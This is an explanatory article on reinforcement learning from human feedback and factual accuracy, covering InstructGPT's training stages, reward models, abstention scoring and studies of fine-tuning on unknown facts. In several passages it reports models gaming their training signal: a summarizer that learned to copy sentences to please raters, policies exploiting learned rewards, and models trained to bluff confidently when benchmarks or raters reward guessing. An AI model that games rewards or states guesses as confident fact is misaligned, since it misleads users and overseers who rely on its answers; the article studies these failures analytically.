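# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it does for factual accuracy, what it costs, and whether open models can afford it

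## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how is it done?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a rater would choose, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017 for video games and simulated robots. OpenAI began applying it to text in 2019, and it became widely known in late 2022, when the company released the chatbot ChatGPT and credited RLHF in the announcement.

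Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly to make models follow instructions. Its proponents also argued that it would make models fabricate less. Whether it does, and whether a group without a large laboratory's budget can afford it, depends a good deal on the details of the procedure, such as who the raters are and what the training rewards.

### Predicting text and answering questions

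A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the step produces a passage. A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens from the web, books and computer code.

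A base model responds to a question by continuing the kind of document in which the question might appear. "What is the capital of France?" may well be followed by "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a longer example using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The prompt was the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, so the base model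 could already produce it. Ai2's post-training (all training that comes after the base model) changed the text around the name.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the underlying problem as an "objective mismatch". Training a base model means minimizing

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $x_t$ that really came next. Nothing in the formula refers to a user or to what the user wants. Truth has no special place in it either. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this objective does not separate important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Suppose a training text reads "Napoleon died in 1821 on a remote island". A model that put its probability on "1831"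 incurs a loss in just the same way as one that put it on "distant", though only the first has a fact wrong. And where the web page is itself mistaken, training raises the probability of the mistake.

For most requests, developers can't train a model directly on the user's goal because nobody can write that goal down as a formula. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a request for something funny. Developers have two ways around this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them, using the same next-token objective as before but on better text. The model imitates these answers without being told what makes them good. RLHF tries to infer what makes answers good from the choices people make between them, and then trains the model towards it. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this assumes that the user's goal can be expressed as a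 numerical score and that a neural network can approximate that score. For accuracy, the first assumption is the weaker one, because a score inferred from people's choices can reward true answers only to the extent that people prefer them.

### Factuality and hallucination

Factuality means how far the statements in an answer are true of the world. A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up and that is false or has no support in its source. The two terms differ in meaning, though people often use them interchangeably. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes them by what a checker needs: judging factuality takes an outside authority on the facts, while judging hallucination takes only the evidence that the model was supposed to use. If a news report gives the wrong number of casualties, a summary that repeats the number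 is unfactual without being a hallucination. A summary with the correct number, which appears nowhere in the report, is true but unsupported.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), also distinguishes hallucination from factuality, and it divides hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations conflict with the text in the prompt, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the model's training data. The division matters when reading RLHF results because a method could make summaries more faithful to their source without improving answers that depend on the model's training alone.

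A model can also avoid errors by abstention, which means saying something like "I don't know" instead of answering. Counting only false statements therefore makes a model that rarely answers look better than it is. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be right.

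### Games, robots and summaries

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward from people, because they wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize success but cannot define it. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games or simulated robots and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict the reward from these choices, while the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, was trained to maximize the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a series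 of backflips. On standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the level it reached with the true reward.

They asked for comparisons instead of marks because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, and almost all later work has kept that choice. They also found that raters need to keep judging the policy's current behaviour throughout training, a finding that has proved as durable. When the team collected comparisons only at the beginning, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The learned reward had captured part of the goal, and the policy had moved into situations that no rater had judged. Judgements of a policy's current outputs, or the outputs themselves, are now called on-policy data.

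Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The language model became the policy, and its action was to write a passage. Raters chose the best of four passages. Five thousand choices were enough to teach the model a cheerful or vivid style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. Summarizing was harder to teach, and after 60,000 choices the model had become what the team called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

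The team checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model by hand. The post supported every statement in 26 of the copying model's summaries, against 8 from a model with supervised training alone, which often swapped names or joined sentences wrongly. Human feedback had improved accuracy in the easiest way available, by teaching the model to copy. The team had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. The same raters preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the team took as a sign that the raters were not measuring what the researchers intended.

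Stiennon and colleagues repeated the work but took more care with the raters. They trained the raters with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gathered judgements in large batches to leave time for quality control. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team used 64,832 comparisons of two summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its summaries beat the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of such gains came from the trained models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the advantage over supervised training.

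### InstructGPT: the prompts and the raters

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summarizing to whatever people asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020. They called the result InstructGPT, and the three stages of its training became the standard recipe. Later in 2022, OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT but collected the data slightly differently.

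| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent in by customers | What people did for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Supplied an example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI took the customers' prompts from its web interface for trying out its models, using at most about 200 from each customer. More than 96% were in English. The contractors classified 46% as requests for some kind of writing, 11% as brainstorming, and only about 12% as open questions, which a model has to answer from what it learned in training. Most of the preference data therefore came from requests that didn't depend mainly on factual knowledge.

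OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write the example answers and do the ranking. They had passed a screening test of how well they agreed with the researchers in ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, and how they handled delicate prompts. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of this particular group, working under OpenAI's instructions, and not "human values" in general.

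OpenAI told the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed that order.

### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce the contractors' example answers. This turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests, and it gives the later stages a workable starting point. The objective mismatch was visible even at this stage. After one pass through the examples, the model's predictions of unseen example answers began to worsen, but the team trained for sixteen passes because raters continued to like the outputs better.

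### Stage two: the reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They replaced its final layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces the score. They used this one reward model for policies of every size because a 175-billion-parameter version was unstable in training and would have required much more compute in the next stage.

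To train the reward model, the team needed preference data, which records which of two answers to a prompt a rater judged better. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking $K$ answers gives a comparison for every pair, or $K(K-1)/2$ in total, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team discarded ties. These pairs are much less informative than the same number of independent comparisons, because all the pairs from one ranking come from one person reading one set of answers. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training rankings at the expense of new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

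The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The fraction in front averages over the pairs from one prompt. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

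If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)=0.73$, so the model implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the rater did prefer the first and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the rater chose the second, in which case training adjusts the scores more. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give identical results, because only the gap counts. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score means that an answer resembles those that raters tended to pick, not that it is good, let alone true.

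Two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors correctly predicted the choices of the rest 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. A reward model was therefore nearly as good at predicting one contractor's choice as another contractor would have been. But contractors disagreed more than a quarter of the time, and most comparisons were labelled by only one of them, so the data give little indication of which comparisons they would have disagreed on.

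### Stage three: reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the SFT model becomes the policy, and people no longer take part in the training. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In each round, the policy wrote 512 answers to customers' prompts, and the reward model scored each answer as a whole. Another network, the value model, estimated how much reward to expect. PPO then made the tokens of answers that scored above this estimate more probable and the tokens of those that scored below it less probable. PPO also "clips" each update, which here removed any gain from changing a token's probability by more than about a fifth at once. Training ran for 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt.

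The reward is a single score for the whole answer, so it doesn't indicate which sentence raised or lowered it. If a paragraph contains one false date, the score doesn't identify the date as the error.

The policy's parameters $\phi$ change so as to make the following as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}\!\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\!\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right].$$

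The first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for an answer that the policy has just written.

The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to the policy's answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the policy now gives each of them twice the probability that the SFT model did. The logarithm of the ratio is $100 \times \log 2 = 69.3$. Multiplying by the team's setting of $\beta = 0.02$ gives a deduction of 1.39, more than the whole gap between the two answers in the example above. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to the rated text it was trained on. A policy that moves far enough from the SFT model will produce odd outputs that score highly but that no rater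 would like. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximize the first two terms exactly. In the present notation it is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At its optimum, then, RLHF reweights answers that the model could already produce. Suppose the SFT model gives a true answer 10% of the time and a false one 90%, the reward model scores the true one 1.0 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the true answer then improve by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and it comes up 45% of the time. If the reward model scores the false answer higher, the same formula makes the true answer less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the theoretical factor would be $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Real training runs stop well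 short of the optimum, and in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments a considerable gap remained after two million samples.

The final term, weighted by $\gamma$, helps preserve abilities GPT-3 already had. Models trained with only the first two terms did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. This loss of ability is called the "alignment tax". To reduce it, the team also trained the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight passages for every answer, and multiplied the resulting gradients (the directions in which to adjust the parameters) by $\gamma = 27.8$. This recovered most of what had been lost, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

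### What the raters preferred

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training took a small fraction of the computing used to train GPT-3.

However, comparisons with GPT-3 mix the effect of RLHF with that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model of the same size separates the two, and InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. Training on human judgements of answers therefore gave a substantial improvement over imitating answers alone, though a smaller one than the 85% win rate against GPT-3 suggests.

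Ziegler and colleagues had warned that it is "perilous" to judge a model using the people who trained it, because success may only show that the model has fitted their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second set of raters who had contributed nothing to the training data. These raters favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so its advantage was not just a fit to the quirks of the forty people who trained it. However, the second raters could still miss errors that any reader would miss, such as a confident wrong date, and their preferences reflected clarity, tone and attention to the instruction as well as accuracy. The preference figures by themselves are therefore not evidence that InstructGPT is more truthful, though the paper does report gains on separate measures of truthfulness.

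### What became of the recipe

Developers now rarely use the three stages in their original form. In Lambert's account, post-training combines three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning still comes first. Preference training follows, using RLHF or a simpler method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the reference answer or a program passes its tests. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt and so needs no value model.

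Tülu 3, from 2024, is the clearest example of this combination. Ai2 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, relied more on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started with over 100,000 examples of worked reasoning and ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the scores levelled off. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with a round that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists for different skills and merging them by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten.

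In a March lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) says that much of the feedback now comes from language models rather than people. He adds that work on human preferences continues, but develops more slowly than other work and is no longer the industry's main focus. Verifiable rewards are appealing when the aim is factual accuracy, because they don't depend on what a rater notices. However, they require an answer that a program can check, and few questions about history or medicine have one.

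How much of this an outsider can repeat depends on what the developer publishes. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek R1, and adapt the model further. This can often be done cheaply with methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. Tülu 3 is between the two, because Ai2 published everything about the post-training but started from Meta's base model, whose data are not public. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 is fully open, and Lambert's lecture describes its training as one of the few large reinforcement learning runs that are.

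Developers have usually released the reward model last, if at all. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that developers had hardly ever released one or evaluated one rigorously, even though the raters' judgements enter the system through it. Without the reward model or the comparisons used to train it, outsiders can't tell how much accuracy counted relative to the other qualities that make an answer pleasant to read.

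## Why might it make a model more truthful than imitation does?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023 that reinforcement learning can make a model more truthful than supervised fine-tuning does. He reasoned that copying other people's answers teaches a model to state facts whether or not it knows them, while scoring the model's own answers can teach it not to state facts it doesn't know. To "know" a fact here means only that the model can produce it fairly reliably when asked. Goldberg spelled out the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

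### Imitating someone who knows more

In Schulman's example, as the news site The Decoder reported it, a model is fine-tuned on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model has almost certainly met this fact already, so fine-tuning adds no knowledge but teaches the model to answer such questions correctly from what it has stored. Now suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", and the base model's training text never mentioned the film. The answer is true, but the model has no stored knowledge to base it on, so it can learn from the example to answer a question about a film with a plausible title.

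The person who wrote the example couldn't have avoided the problem, since contractors can't see what the model knows. Goldberg describes two things a model might do when trained on a fact it doesn't know. It might memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with any other question. Or it might generalize from the example and learn to make things up. He applies this only to questions that call for the model's own knowledge. Summaries and translations take their facts from the prompt, and short stories don't need to be factual.

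The training objective also shows why imitation can teach a model to guess. Suppose contractors look up the birthdays of obscure people and write them down as example answers, and the model knows none of them. If the model can't tell the cases apart, its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, about 1/365 for each date and zero for "I don't know". A perfectly trained imitator therefore names a date every time and is wrong about 364 times in 365, even though every example it learned from was correct.

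Two years earlier, Gao (2021) had made the general point in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model imitating a better-informed person has to guess at the information it lacks, and then acts as confidently as the person who had it. Gao added that nothing in the output marks the guess.

Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, requires the teacher to know only whether an answer is true, not what the model has learned. If the model invents a title for the Han Solo film, the scorer gives the answer a low score. Over many such questions, these low scores make "I don't know" the better response, provided that something inside the model differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Schulman thought such a difference existed, at least for simple questions. In his view, examples can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but reinforcement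 learning has to teach it when to do so. The examples are still necessary because, as Goldberg points out, the scorer can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it.

### When abstaining pays

Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on the scores. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

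$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 0$ the threshold is 0, so the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With $c = 1$ it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $c = 3$ only if its chance of being right is above 75%. On questions that a model gets right 60% of the time, answering scores an average of 0.6 points at $c = 0$, 0.2 at $c = 1$ and −0.6 at $c = 3$, so only $c = 3$ would train it to abstain on them.

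Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the field mostly works with $c = 0$. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure has a higher expected score on all nine than the one that abstains. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are therefore selecting for guessing.

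Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence level $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is the threshold formula solved for $c$. The penalty is 1 for a confidence of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same arithmetic limits the case for reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward that gives 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else also has $c = 0$, so it trains a model to guess, even though every answer it scores is the model's own.

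In RLHF nobody sets $c$ at all. The reward model infers it from the raters' choices, and raters miss errors. Suppose they catch a false answer with probability $d$ and otherwise take it for a true one. Answering then pays whenever

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d(1+c)}.$$

If raters dislike a caught error enough to make $c = 3$, the threshold is 75% when they catch every error, as before, and 50% when they catch half. When they catch only a quarter, it drops to 0, and the model does best by always answering. How strongly RLHF discourages invention therefore depends as much on how well raters check facts as on how much they mind errors.

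According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that raters often lack the information to verify a statement, and that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also said that OpenAI's reward model, which learned from rankings, predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful measure of how much better. Long answers add to the problem because they usually mix true and false statements.

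### Copying a stronger model

The argument also applies to open models trained to imitate stronger ones. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base models on answers from OpenAI's models, a form of distillation that cost little and seemed to work very well. Alpaca and Vicuna were the best-known results. Schulman and Goldberg both predicted that such copies would hallucinate more, because many of the stronger model's answers contain facts that the weaker model hasn't learned, which makes them "Solo" examples for the copy. Goldberg added that the copy might learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, wherever the original had abstained.

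In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much imitation achieves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Their broad data set combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They also built a narrow set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers by prompting ChatGPT to imitate Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions about the kinds of people and things found in Wikipedia.

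About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, however, broad copying made the models worse:

| Model | Before copying | After broad copying | After copying factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

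ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The copies had instead picked up its manner. An automatic judge found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's outputs and in 98% of those from the copy with the most training data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and that copy 81%. In one example, the copy's explanation of a reinforcement learning algorithm had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong. The crowd workers' ratings also show a risk for RLHF, since raters who miss such errors when judging copies will miss them when producing preference data.

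These results agree with Schulman's prediction but don't establish his explanation. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The rise after copying factual answers doesn't count against him either, because Natural Questions doesn't reward abstaining or penalize errors, so a model that had learned to bluff would lose no points. A proper test would have counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. The study also had no copy trained further with reinforcement learning, so it can't show that feedback would have done better.

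Later evidence on copied data is scarce. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples. The model's accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the best level reached during any of their training runs. They then repeated the training with a penalty for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of the same model, which is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF. With the penalty, accuracy ended at 85.2%, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Copying therefore reduced accuracy, but by less than the 2023 results suggested, and a change to supervised training was enough to prevent the loss.

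### Training on facts the model does not know

The conversations a model is trained to imitate contain some facts it already knows and some it doesn't, and the proportion is usually not measured. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues controlled that proportion in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

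The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions was at its best, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. The harm came with longer training. After fifty passes the model had memorized everything, and a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% on the test questions. On facts that the base model had consistently got right, the drop was from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all their runs, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

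$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\,f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where the two fractions are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown examples the model has learned. Learning unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, also lowered accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had said.

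Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, later found evidence for a different cause. They taught Qwen 2.5 that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both kinds taught the model to state things it could not have known, so if the damage came from a general habit of making things up, it should have been equal. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts and names that were partly code, the damage grew steadily as the names became more realistic. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model stores in a similar form. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

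This is a good explanation of why fine-tuning damages knowledge a model already has. But Schulman's main concern was whether a model bluffs or abstains when it never knew the answer. The invented places don't test that, because the accuracy figures cover only real places the model had known.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesised that a model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. The model's choices on new unfamiliar questions drifted towards an even split between B and C, though it still favoured the correct answer on familiar ones.

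They then compared three ways of labelling trivia questions for training. When every question was labelled with its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When only the unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", it increasingly gave that response instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were placed regardless of familiarity, and the model abstained about equally often on questions it knew and questions it didn't. This comes close to directly demonstrating Schulman's claim. Examples written without checking what the model knows can teach it to say "I don't know", but not which questions to say it on.

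Kang and colleagues also ran the experiment twice with PPO, changing only the score for abstaining. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $5p - 3$ on average. When abstaining also scored −3, any chance of being right made answering the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering was better only if $p$ was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained. For example, a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

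### Two objections

Commenters on Goldberg's essay raised the first objection. They asked why, if fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, the "Solo" example wouldn't teach the model that the film is called *Solo*. One compared fine-tuning to ordinary pretraining, which people don't usually think teaches models to lie.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually memorized every unknown fact, and Kaplan and colleagues' drift penalty let a model learn thousands of new facts while losing only about 2 points on old ones, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning. But learning about *Solo* doesn't help a model answer a question about a film that wasn't in its training data. Its answer to that question still depends only on the habit it learned in training.

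Fine-tuning that resembles pretraining doesn't protect against bluffing, because pretraining also produces it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. The error rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

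The second objection is a stronger one against Goldberg's claim that supervised training can't avoid teaching models to make things up "because we don't know what the model knows". Developers can find out, at least for short factual questions, by asking the model repeatedly and checking its answers. They can then drop the examples it doesn't know or relabel them. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, dropping them removed most of the harm from long training. When the model didn't know half of the training set, relabelling those examples "I don't know" produced a model that answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right.

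Which of these two models is better depends on the penalty $c$ for a wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, the relabelled model gets about 36 right and 22 wrong, and the model that always answers gets 43 right and 57 wrong. At $c = 0$ the model that always answers scores higher, 43 to 36. At $c = 1$ the relabelled model scores higher, 14 to −14. Supervised fine-tuning produced this difference without any reinforcement learning.

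Filtering has its own drawbacks. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model outputs to sort their data, and they note that it is unclear how to sort long answers, in which one paragraph may hold a dozen facts. Kang and colleagues add that relabelling a long answer means rewriting it to leave out only what the model doesn't know, which is expensive to do by hand. Reinforcement learning has a practical advantage here because a scorer can mark down a false sentence without anyone writing a better one.

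### Feedback on the model's own answers

Sorting examples by what the model knows requires collecting its answers and checking them against the truth. This is feedback on the model's own answers, even though it reaches the model through supervised training. Goldberg's definition of reinforcement learning already covered any method with an external scoring function. The part of the argument that still holds is that a model can't learn the limits of its knowledge from text written without reference to that knowledge. Something has to compare the model's statements with the truth, and the training has to penalize a false statement more than silence.

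The feedback doesn't have to come from people. Human preferences aren't an obviously good source of it, since crowd workers missed many of the imitation models' errors. One commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the supervised models hallucinated less than the ones trained with PPO.

Kang and colleagues showed that the method can make longer answers more accurate without human raters. They trained Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries, using an automatic fact-checker to label the reward model's training data. Each true statement added 2 points and each false one subtracted 3, so a statement was worth including only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 47% of the statements in the biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53%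 and 54% when the reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and to 64% and 80% when it was trained on Llama 2's own answers.

The gap between the two reward models has the same cause as the "Solo" problem. GPT-3.5's answers contained true statements that Llama 2 could not recognize as true, so a reward model built on Llama 2 learned from them to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Llama 2's own answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the reward model trained on those answers learned to give such claims lower scores. The policy trained with this second reward model wrote vaguer answers with fewer errors on obscure subjects. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because the supervised model was trained to copy reference texts that nobody had filtered to remove facts it hadn't already learned.

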